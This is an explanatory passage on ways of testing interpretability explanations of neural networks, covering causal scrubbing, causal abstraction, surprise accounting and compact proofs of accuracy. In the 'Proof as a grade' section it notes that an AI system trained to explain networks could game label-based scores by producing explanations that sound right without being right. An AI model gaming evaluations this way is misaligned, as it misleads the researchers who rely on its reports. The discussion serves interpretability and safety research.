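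A hypothesis can also match all the outputs and still get the mechanism wrong. One of the hand-built computations takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis is that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss is 0, even though the hypothesis leaves out the two reciprocals that the computation takes. The difference can matter outside the test data. For x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 2, the first condition is true and the second is false. A more detailed hypothesis would have exposed the difference. Similarly, a hypothesis that a network sorts a list passes whatever method the network uses, but one that specifies the steps of quicksort would fail on a network that uses mergesort.

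Some false hypotheses pass because they contain information that the network lacks. Suppose that a model has to guess the last bit of a hash and cannot compute it. In easy mode, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model guesses only in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, which scores 0. If both modes are equally common, it averages 0.25 points. Under the false hypothesis that the model outputs the correct bit in hard mode, scrubbing may replace a hard question with any easy question on which the model happened to guess that bit. Half of its "I don't know" answers then turn into correct ones, and the average score rises to about 2.6.

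Adding a true detail to a hypothesis can also lower its score. Redwood Research describes networks in which one component applies a rule of thumb and another inhibits it. Suppose the rule adds 3 points to the right answer, the inhibiting component subtracts 1, and a third component adds 1. The total is 3, so a hypothesis that includes only the rule looks complete. Correctly adding the inhibiting component reduces the predicted total to 2 until someone also finds the third component. ARC's heuristic arguments have the same property. For example, a correct observation about even numbers can push the estimate for twin primes too far.

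In other cases, a true detail lowers a score that was too high. Suppose that a network gives the right answer plus an error of either 1 or −1, so its average squared error is 1. If an experimenter writes the error as the sum of two equal halves and lets scrubbing sample them separately, the halves cancel half the time and the average squared error falls to 0.5. Adding the true detail that both halves depend on the same input brings it back to 1. A falling score can therefore mean either that the new detail is false or that the earlier score was too high. When the parenthesis checker's score fell from 88% to 72% as the hypothesis became more specific, Redwood's researchers concluded that some of the details were subtly wrong, but they needed knowledge of the network to tell which ones.

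They attribute these failures to defeasible reasoning, and propose letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis to change its score. In the XOR example, an opponent could point out that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Scrubbing would then leave the wrong answers for 01 and 11 unchanged, and the average error would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. A hypothesis survives if no true addition changes its score much.

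To run this contest, the program has to combine two hypotheses, just as ARC's heuristic estimator has to combine a set of arguments. If both hypotheses use the same graph, the program can combine them by allowing only the swaps that both allow. But each side may represent the network with a different graph, and the two graphs may not be compatible. ARC had worked on essentially this problem by 2022 without solving it.

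### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes more use of the proposed algorithm than causal scrubbing does. An experimenter changes the same step in both the network and the algorithm, and checks that the outputs still agree. For example, a network that is supposed to test whether z₁ > 3 or z₂ > 3 should answer no on an input that begins (1, 2). The experimenter replaces A's activation with its value on an input that begins (9, 0), and makes the matching change in the algorithm, whose answer becomes yes. The network passes this trial if its answer also becomes yes, and interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials it passes. Causal scrubbing would never make this replacement, because 1 and 9 are on different sides of 3. Causal scrubbing checks that permitted swaps leave behaviour unchanged, while causal abstraction also checks that other swaps change it as predicted.

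Geiger and colleagues fit both methods into one mathematical framework, in which causal scrubbing is a very simple case. The high-level model for causal scrubbing has three variables: the input, whether scrubbing has taken place, and the output. The hypothesis about what the network computes is not part of this model because nobody intervenes on it.

Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared causal scrubbing and causal abstraction with a third method that checks each step of a computation separately, and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. For example, an interpretation in which every node stores the whole input always passes causal scrubbing, because no two different inputs count as equivalent. Causal abstraction would usually reject it. If a node stored the whole input, replacing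 its activation with one from another input should make the network behave as if it had received that other input, but a real network would produce some mixture of the two behaviors. Causal scrubbing, however, can combine more inputs in one run. If a node affects the output both directly and through another node, scrubbing can use a different input for each route, and may find an error that swapping activations in the ordinary graph would miss.

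Both methods compare only final outputs, so an imaginary mechanism with no effect on the output can pass either test. They also let small errors build up. Suppose a network simulates a chaotic pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation is the same program with 32-bit numbers. After a long enough run, the explanation will look completely wrong, although the step-by-step method would find only a small error.

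Causal abstraction is further from a heuristic argument than scrubbing. Like scrubbing, it runs the network on examples, but it has no presumption of independence, because every part the experimenter leaves alone keeps its ordinary connection to the input.

### One network, many explanations

To apply causal abstraction, researchers must locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A variable may be spread across many neurons, so they use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back to activations. They usually restrict the map to linear functions, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them, and train it to make the swaps succeed.

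Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
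- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a sufficiently complicated map identify every input, and the third lets it select an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires, so the test attributes to the network computation that the map performs.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. But their experiments show that training can find maps that work on held-out examples. They used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm detects the order of the names and then chooses one. With non-linear maps, randomly initialized models of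 every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. For the largest model, simpler maps began to succeed as training progressed, so the complexity of the map a network needs may be informative.

One algorithm failed to match the network on a task about whether pairs of numbers were equal, staying at around 50% even with non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the information was present in the network. For two other algorithms on the same task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored certain variables. This difference vanished with non-linear maps.

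The theorem does not apply to causal scrubbing, because scrubbing does not train a map to improve the score. However, scrubbing lets the experimenter rewrite the network in any way that preserves its outputs, so a very complicated rewrite could also contain much of the explanation.

Restricting the form of an explanation doesn't guarantee that only one will pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They searched exhaustively and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted with perfect interchange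 intervention accuracy.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues did not use causal scrubbing, and a test that resamples activations might reject many of these circuits. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would resolve the ambiguity, because two quite different explanations may differ in size by only one node. Whether having several explanations is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities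 and make the same predictions.

If we treat explanations as heuristic arguments, having many of them is not a problem in itself. There can be many valid arguments about the same number, and ARC's estimator is supposed to accept them together. Having many becomes a problem when researchers use one explanation to decide whether a network is behaving normally on a new input, because explanations that agree on all the old inputs may disagree on the new one.

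### Scoring hypotheses by surprise

Even if a hypothesis survives all this, the percentage is hard to interpret. A few months after the original post, Shlegeris wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant, and that he could not say whether a score of 50% meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. One tentative proposal is to use ARC's surprise accounting, which adds the explanation's length in bits to the surprise that remains once the explanation is given. The same method would then apply to both causal scrubbing and models of a network's activations.

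For causal scrubbing, the proposal starts by giving every path from input to output its own random input. With T paths and a dataset of |D| inputs, there are |D|^T combinations. An explanation rules some of them out by requiring certain paths to share an input or to keep the real one. If N combinations remain, the explanation's size is log₂(|D|^T / N) bits.

With no explanation, each of the AND gate's two paths has its own input and the estimate is 1/4, so unimportant nodes are no longer correlated by default. If the dataset has 1,024 inputs, requiring both paths to use the same input takes 10 bits and gives the right answer, 1/2. Requiring only that each path's input match the reference input on one binary feature, the value of X or Y, gives the same answer but takes 2 bits, because a quarter of the input combinations meet the requirement. The hypothesis that everything matters now takes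 the maximum number of bits, 20, instead of automatically scoring 100%.

An activation model describes how likely each pattern of activations is. The simplest version treats activations as independent except for pairs listed in the explanation, whose covariance the model tracks. The explanation's complexity could be measured by the number of pairs listed, or by the information they add about the activations. The remaining surprise depends on how improbable the network's real outputs are under the model.

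Unlike scrubbing, such a model can calculate its estimate from the weights, layer by layer, but it may lose information in the process. Suppose a network computes a complicated function h(x) in one layer, computes it again in the next, and outputs 1 if the two results match, so the output is always 1. A model that can describe h(x) only as a random bit will estimate the probability of a match as 1/2. Scrubbing avoids this error if both computations run on the same input, because it runs the real h.

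The proposal has no supporting experiments, and it leaves open whether to penalize an explanation for the bits needed to write it down, the information it adds or the computation needed to use it. These measures can give different results. Counting only the bits would also leave a loophole, because an estimator with a built-in option to run the whole network would need just one bit to switch that option on and produce a perfect estimate. Causal scrubbing already runs the network in every round, so a fair comparison with activation models would have to count that computation.

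## How compact proofs turn an interpretation into a guarantee

Causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a good score when its errors happen to cancel. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the score with a theorem that a small network's accuracy is at least some number b. Jason Gross and seven colleagues used their understanding of the network to prove this bound with far less computation than running the network on every input.

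They first reverse-engineered the network with ordinary interpretability methods. They then wrote a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and proved on paper that the bound holds for any weights. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The researchers used their interpretation to design the program, but the proof does not assume that the interpretation is true. If it is false, the bound is still valid but low.

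Gross and his colleagues judge a proof by its length and its tightness, meaning how close its bound is to the network's true accuracy. The written argument is short compared with the weights, so they measure length by the arithmetic done by the program that computes the bound. They don't count time spent studying the network. Even someone who understands nothing about a network can shorten the proof by accepting a looser bound. For example, running the network on half the inputs and counting the rest as failures takes half the computation and can guarantee up to 50% accuracy. An interpretation has to improve on this trade-off to be useful.

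A short proof can't look at every input separately, so it has to cover whole groups of inputs at once. Wherever the interpretation leaves something open, the proof assumes the most harmful possibility. The paper calls this "pessimal ablation". Resampling ablation replaces an unexplained activation with a typical value, and a proof in effect replaces it with the worst one. (The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and the paper leaves computer rounding errors to future work.)

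### A network that finds the largest number

The main experiment uses a one-layer, attention-only transformer with one attention head. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to run them all and compare each guarantee with the true accuracy. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the number of possible inputs. The average copy is correct on 99.92% of all inputs.

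Information reaches the output by three paths. The attention path determines how much weight each of the four numbers receives. The copying path turns the weighted numbers into scores for the 64 possible answers. The direct path adds a contribution from the last number alone.

Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. In the sequence 10, 52, 53, 7, the 53 gets about 77% of the attention and the 52 gets nearly all the rest. The copying path then raises the output score of whatever number the head attends to, so 53 gets the highest output score. Near-ties are harder. In the sequence 52, 52, 52, 53, the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention.

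Everything else contributes little. Deleting the part of the attention path that depends on a number's position changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

### Three proofs of the same fact

The brute-force proof uses no knowledge of the network. It runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, and its bound is the exact accuracy.

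The cubic proof uses the separation into paths and the fact that order hardly matters. Take the sequence 10, 30, 53, 7. The program considers simpler sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as 10, 10, 53, 7 and 30, 30, 53, 7. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 10s and 30s can't affect the result more harmfully than the worse of the two would alone. The researchers prove that if a network of this design is right on all the simpler sequences, it is right on the original too. Three numbers and a count describe each simpler sequence, and the program assumes the worst possible order, so the number of cases scales with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power. Most of the saving comes from calculating each path once and reusing the results. The proof needs about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force,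 and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. It relies on a more specific fact, that attention to a number rises with its size and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. The program can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst copying behaviour found in that group. It counts a sequence as a failure if another number comes too close to the largest without equalling it. Always requiring a gap of at least six would count 28% of all sequences as failures before anything else was checked, so the program sets the gap case by case. It guarantees 70.2% accuracy with about 2^21 operations.

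About half of that guarantee comes from how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose one path contributes k and another contributes −k, where k depends on the input and ranges from −10 to 10. The total is always 0, but a program that takes the worst value of each path separately will add −10 twice and return −20, even though k can't be −10 and 10 at once. The researchers' "mean+diff trick" moves the average of one path into the other before taking the worst cases, so the shared part cancels. Without this trick, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

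| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | Separate paths; order hardly matters | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | Attention rises with size and hardly depends on the last number | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | A single "size" for each number explains nearly all the attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
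| Quadratic attention | The same fact, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

In a network this small, the last two proofs take no less computation to check than the sub-cubic one. But as the network gets larger, the computation they need for the attention path grows more slowly.

The cubic proof saves far more computation on longer inputs. The researchers trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation that went into training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average of 88.4% accuracy.

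### What 102 proof strategies showed

Gross and his colleagues wrote 102 variants of these proofs, 100 of them sub-cubic, and ran them on the 151 networks. They drew two conclusions, both from evidence they call preliminary.

The researchers conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. They measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values it has to look up instead of deducing. Brute force looks up 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 values in total. The cubic proof needs about 2^14, and the shortest proofs about 2^12. Part of this relation follows from the definition, since looking up fewer values takes less arithmetic. Better evidence is that the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, apparently because they don't know how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.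 They also learned from a successful proof that the direct path can't depend much on the last number, because replacing that path with its average over all last numbers hardly affected the bound.

The other conclusion is that a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Some proofs treat attention as depending on a single size for each number. This approximation is more accurate in some of the 151 networks than in others, and the bounds were higher where it was more accurate. Differences in faithfulness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound in the group of proofs with the clearest trend, and for between 22% and 42% in the larger tasks.

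Across all the proofs, however, more understanding is associated with worse bounds. The shortest proofs use the most detailed interpretations, but they also simplify the network most, which loses accuracy. More understanding is associated with better bounds only among proofs of similar length.

### Structureless noise

The guarantee drops from 67.5% to 31.6% between the last two rows of the table, although both proofs use the same fact about the network. The difference comes from structureless noise, the many small interactions that follow no known pattern but that a proof must still bound.

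To calculate attention scores, the network multiplies four matrices, which are tables of numbers. One component of the product, the "size" of each number, is about 620 times as large as the next. The rest looks random. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview from early 2025, Gross told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he thought deleting this random-looking part improves the network's performance. It would therefore count as irrelevant in an ablation test. But it isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it never does harm.

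The low-rank proof does enough multiplication to measure how large the rest of the product is. The quadratic proof has to work from the four separate matrices, so it splits each one into a simple part and a small remainder. Multiplying these four sums gives 16 terms, 15 of which contain at least one remainder. Each entry in these terms is a sum of many small positive and negative numbers, which mostly cancel in the real network. The quadratic proof doesn't compute their signs, so it must allow for the case in which they all have the same sign.

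A small example shows how the cancellation gets lost. Suppose two units have activations of 1 and −1, and each connects to two outputs with weights of 3 and 0. Their contributions cancel, so both outputs are 0, and so is the difference between them. The paper's shortcut for bounding this difference multiplies the absolute value of each activation by the largest gap between that unit's weights, then adds the results. This gives a bound of 3 + 3 = 6.

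The overestimate compounds with every multiplication. Suppose that every entry of the four remainders has size s and a random sign. Multiplying the remainders in this network takes three sums over 32 dimensions, so each entry of the product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size s⁴. With random signs, the terms partly cancel, and the total is typically about √32,768 s⁴, or 181s⁴. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the total is 32,768s⁴, which is 181 times larger. Another matrix of the same width would multiply this ratio by √32, or about 5.7. In the real network, the researchers found that the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

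The inflated error lowers the accuracy that can be proved on sequences with numbers close to the largest. Neighbouring numbers differ by only about 1.24 in attention score. If a program can show only that noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 6, it can't rule out that a number four below the largest receives more attention. It then can't count any sequence containing such a number as correct, even if the network gets nearly all of them right.

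Multiplying the matrices would solve the problem here, and Gross thinks this would take a manageable amount of computation even in large networks if they consisted only of matrix multiplications. But most networks apply a non-linear step between multiplications, such as setting negative values to zero. A program would have to consider all the ways these steps could interact, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input. The paper speculates that there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up from layer to layer. If so, even a complete understanding of the mechanisms the network uses to perform its task would not give a short proof.

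Gross thinks changing the network is more promising. Further training might suppress noise that serves no purpose. Noise from other circuits is harder to remove, because the network needs those circuits for other tasks. For example, a network can store many features as random directions that barely overlap, but confirming this requires comparing every pair. He suggested choosing the directions systematically, so that a proof could bound the overlap with less computation.

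### Modular addition

Max-of-K networks have no multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, the parts of a transformer that contain non-linear neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a network with an MLP layer. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks place each number on a circle. In the version that Yip and his colleagues studied, attention averages the two positions. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half their sum. The MLP layer then doubles the angle, and the network outputs the answer whose position matches best. Researchers had previously confirmed the doubling by running every input, but nobody had explained how the neurons produce it.

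Yip and colleagues found that the 512 neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron has an angle φ that determines which inputs activate it, and it affects the answers at an angle of almost exactly 2φ. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a frequency k, which says how quickly the numbers go round the circle, the neurons together approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)),

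where ReLU sets negative values to zero and the integral runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the usual way of approximating an area by hand.

This turns a question about a network into a question about how well rectangles approximate an area. The slope of the main part of the curve is never more than 2, so the error within each rectangle depends only on its width and position. One calculation covers every pair of inputs, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of neurons. It guarantees that the relative error is no more than 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 1 is informative, but the actual errors are only 0.03 to 0.05. Errors from rectangles that are too high partly cancel errors from those that are too low, and the researchers don't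 know a way to account for this with little computation. The bound also applies only to the MLP layer's approximation, not to the network's accuracy.

The same work explained a mismatch between the averaging method and the network's output scores. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 12 and 6 on a clock, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so averaging should give weak scores for such pairs. But the network's scores fit a formula without this weakness better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller signal in the same neurons that earlier accounts had missed. This signal has twice the main frequency and supports the right answer exactly where the main signal fades.

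They trained 151 networks in all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, as the explanation requires. In those 100, the integral was a close approximation for 82% of the frequencies, and the median error bound for those frequencies was 0.40.

### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two of these rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

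Researchers published two conflicting explanations of how such networks work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes a network that represents each permutation as a matrix and uses its neurons to multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later proposed that neurons detect sets of permutations, such as all those that move object 1 to position 3. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined permutation belongs to its set. Otherwise the neuron is active and favours answers outside the set.

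Wu and colleagues found a structure that fits both observations. In the most common case, the network contains five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and permutations shuffle these points just as they shuffle the five objects. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. This small minimum also explains why the networks learn this representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which needs at least 100.

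In an ideal network of this kind, an answer's score depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. All 14,400 pairs of inputs are then equivalent, so a single run is enough to find the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. The program builds this ideal network from the interpretation and calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than the greatest possible difference, the real network must also give the correct answer.

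The researchers trained 100 networks and tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy, using first Stander and colleagues' explanation and then their own. The older explanation gave a bound of 0% in every case. The new one guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force took, but close to 0% for roughly half. Many of the networks with failed bounds turned out not to have the proposed structure. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and others used inconsistent weights across pairs, which broke the ideal network's symmetry. Excluding these two kinds of network raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%.

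All 100 networks had the properties the two earlier papers reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the problem. Stander and colleagues had also run causal interventions on their networks and found nothing that contradicted their explanation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be correct, they got results in the same direction.

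A failed proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The older explanation contains true observations about individual neurons, but a guarantee of 0% doesn't reflect them. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the explanation into a program.

### Proof as a grade

Gross began this work to get proofs about networks. He found them so hard to obtain that he came to value them more as a way to grade interpretations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, also treats compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

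Gross's main argument is that proofs are harder to game than neuron labels when researchers train a powerful AI system to explain networks. Such a system will learn to produce whatever scores well. A label can sound right without being right, and it is hard to say how much a correct one helps. With a proof, the program's bound is valid whatever interpretation the program receives, so claiming that the network is perfect doesn't improve the score. The system can score better only by making the bound tighter or the proof shorter, and Gross thinks that both require real understanding.

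Causal scrubbing lacks this protection, since the hypothesis that the whole network matters gets a perfect score. Penalizing hypotheses with many parts doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone could put the whole network into one part. Measuring the length of the description would reward "It outputs the largest number", which is a very short description of a perfect Max-of-K network but doesn't explain how the network finds that number. Gross measures the work needed to establish the behaviour from the weights, and the short description doesn't reduce that work.

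A proof also has to account for behaviour that doesn't occur. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would describe the body's growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a lethal poison. He thinks interpretability researchers spend a lot of time on the processes that produce a behaviour and very little on showing that nothing else disrupts it.

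He says existing interpretability research does horribly by this standard. It can slightly improve on brute force, or produce a very compact proof with a bound slightly above zero. He is more positive about its record of discovering how networks can do things at all.

The grade can be too low for reasons unrelated to the interpretation. In Max-of-K, one proof that simplifies the direct path guarantees 63.3% accuracy. Another uses the same simplification but bounds the error more crudely, and guarantees only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Both proofs reflect the same understanding of the model. Gross says that essentially all the work in these proofs goes into error terms of this kind. A high grade is therefore trustworthy, but a low one may reflect noise or an unskilful proof.

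The grade also depends on which theorem is proved. Filan objected that a bound on average performance would not rule out a rare catastrophe, or an output that looks good without being good. Gross replied that the same proofs can give extra weight to the worst cases, because they already divide the inputs into groups and bound each one, though the guarantees may become much weaker. He also argued that a short enough proof of even a weak safety property would show people how the network achieves it, and so help them see where a network could look safe without being safe. Filan said that such a powerful tool sounded too good to expect, and Gross agreed that pessimism was warranted.

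### Larger networks and automated proof

ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable, partly because a proof would have to rule out every hidden neuron that might cancel a circuit's effect, like the anti-detector in ARC's curve example. A network's good behaviour may also depend on facts that are very likely true but that nobody can prove, such as how often zero appears in the digits of π, so a proof of that behaviour may be out of reach or may not exist.

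Gross largely agrees about the models that companies deploy today. He expects no compact proofs about them, except ones that run the model on nearly every input and skip a few near-duplicates. He thinks compact proofs might be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to retrain a network until it matches its interpretation, and he knows of no fundamental obstacle to that. For guarantees about behaviour, though, he would usually prefer to have an AI system write an ordinary program for the task and prove things about that program.

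Two papers from 2026 continue the search for guarantees. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies the main bottleneck as writing the proofs, which people had so far done by hand for each network. It looks for a more general method using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations in all layers at once as combinations of a few features from a large set. A proof could then go through the features instead of the inputs, provided that the features barely interact. Gross, who advised the project in its early weeks, expected the bounds to be almost worthless but hoped the calculation would show which features interact and so need more study.

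*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves that a circuit reliably stands in for the network it came from. The proofs cover continuous ranges of inputs and of the values an experimenter might substitute for activations outside the circuit, whereas causal scrubbing can test only the substitutions it draws. The paper also proves several forms of minimality, meaning that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Its experiments use existing tools for verifying neural networks and give substantially stronger guarantees than sampling does, but these guarantees don't show that anyone understands what the circuit computes.

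AI systems can now do much of this work. In early 2025, Gross already thought that the best models could write routine proofs about software if a proof-checking program pointed out their mistakes. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. They could write a separate proof for every network and look for better bookkeeping of the kind that doubled the sub-cubic guarantee, which would make a low grade more informative. Their search time would not count against the proof, because only the time needed to check it counts.

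A better prover can't make a proof shorter than the shortest one that exists. A program that certifies a network must at least read the weights, and if it can't show with little computation that the noise cancels, it has to assume the worst case or do the full calculation. Gross said that confirming that many random directions barely overlap without comparing every pair would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. AI systems have begun to solve such problems, but the solution to this one could be a proof that no faster method exists.

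## What each method does with the unexplained part of a network

An interpretation never accounts for everything in a network. In the Max-of-K networks, for example, researchers understand how attention picks out the largest number, but not the many small leftover terms that feed into every output. To get a figure for the network's accuracy, a method has to replace the unexplained part with something, and the methods differ most in the replacement they use.

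Ablation deletes the unexplained part of a network, and causal scrubbing resamples its activations from other inputs. A compact proof bounds its worst-case effect, and a heuristic estimate presumes that it is independent of everything else. Given the same interpretation, these methods can produce accuracies as far apart as 0% and 100%.

### An invented network

The following example is invented so that the figures are easy to check. A network has to report the sign of s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It computes

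Y = 3.2s + 0.5(e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀)

and answers with the sign of Y. Each e is also +1 or −1, half the time each. Researchers understand the term 3.2s but not the ten e's.

Suppose first that the e's are independent of s and of each other. When s is +1, the network fails only if the e's add up to −8 or −10. A sum of −8 gives Y = 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign, while a sum of −6 gives 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, which is still right. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of e's, one adds up to −10 and ten add up to −8. The case of s = −1 is a mirror image, so the true accuracy is 1013/1024, or 98.9%. Brute force finds this figure by running all 2,048 combinations of s and the e's. The other methods do less work:

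- Mean ablation sets each e to its average, 0. That leaves Y = 3.2s, which always has the right sign, so the accuracy comes out as 100%.
- Causal scrubbing keeps s and takes the e's from a random input. The new e's follow the same distribution as the old ones, so the accuracy comes out as 98.9%.
- A simple proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that a sum is never larger in size than the sizes of its terms added together. The noise could therefore reach 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is more than 3.2. The proof can't exclude failure on any input, so it certifies 0%.
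- A heuristic estimate treats the e's as independent, works out how often each sum occurs, and returns 98.9%.

The proof is very sensitive to the size of the noise. If the coefficient were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the noise could never exceed 3, and the same proof would certify 100% no matter how the e's were related. At 0.33 it would certify 0% again, although the network would fail on only one combination in 1,024.

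A proof can do better if it establishes more facts. If it shows that no two e's are correlated, the noise has a variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, then shows that the noise reaches 3.2 on at most 2.5/3.2² = 24.4% of inputs, so the proof would certify 75.6%. But it would have to cover 45 pairs of e's, and in a real network it can take a lot of computation to show that even one pair of activations is uncorrelated over all inputs. A heuristic estimate assumes that activations are uncorrelated unless someone points out a correlation.

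### When the remainder has structure

Now suppose that all ten e's are copies of one hidden bit, h, which is unrelated to s. The network computes Y = 3.2s + 5h, so h always determines the sign, and the answer is right only half the time. If every e is instead the opposite of s, then Y = 3.2s − 5s = −1.8s, and the answer is always wrong.

| Method | Independent e's | Copies of one hidden bit | Opposites of s |
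|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 98.9% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean ablation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrubbing, one random input for all the e's | 98.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Scrubbing, a separate random input for each e | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Triangle-inequality proof | at least 0% | at least 0% | at least 0% |
| Heuristic estimate, no relation pointed out | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Heuristic estimate, relation pointed out | 98.9% | 50% | 0% |

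The proof's bound holds in every column because the proof doesn't assume the e's are unrelated. The heuristic estimate stays at 98.9% until someone points out the relation, then falls to the true accuracy.

With the hidden bit, the result of scrubbing depends on how the experimenter draws the random inputs. In Redwood Research's definition of the algorithm, unimportant parts that feed the same operation share one random input. The replacement e's are then all copies of that input's hidden bit, so the scrubbed accuracy is 50%, the same as the true accuracy, and the hypothesis that only s matters passes. As the hypothesis implies, the e's contain no information about s, but the result does not show that the ten small disturbances act as one large one. If the experimenter draws a separate input for each e, the scrubbed accuracy rises to 98.9%, and the gap of 49 percentage points shows that some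 relation among the e's matters.

Running the intact network on twenty inputs would also reveal the problem, since a network with 98.9% accuracy would almost never get ten of them wrong. Under ARC's rules, these twenty results would barely change the heuristic estimate, but researchers would still learn from them that they had missed some structure and should look for it.

Even when causal scrubbing gets the average error right, it moves the errors to different inputs. Suppose one neuron represents two unrelated features, x₁ and x₂, each with an average of zero. The task requires a weighted sum of x₁² and x₂², but the neuron outputs (cx₁ + dx₂)². This expands to c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂, where the last term is interference between the two features. If an experimenter declares the interference unimportant and resamples it, inputs that suffered from interference may look fine while others look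 worse. The average squared error stays the same because the interference is uncorrelated with the rest of the error. If another part of the network were correcting for the interference, resampling would separate each error from its correction, and the average squared error would change.

### Neurons that cancel each other

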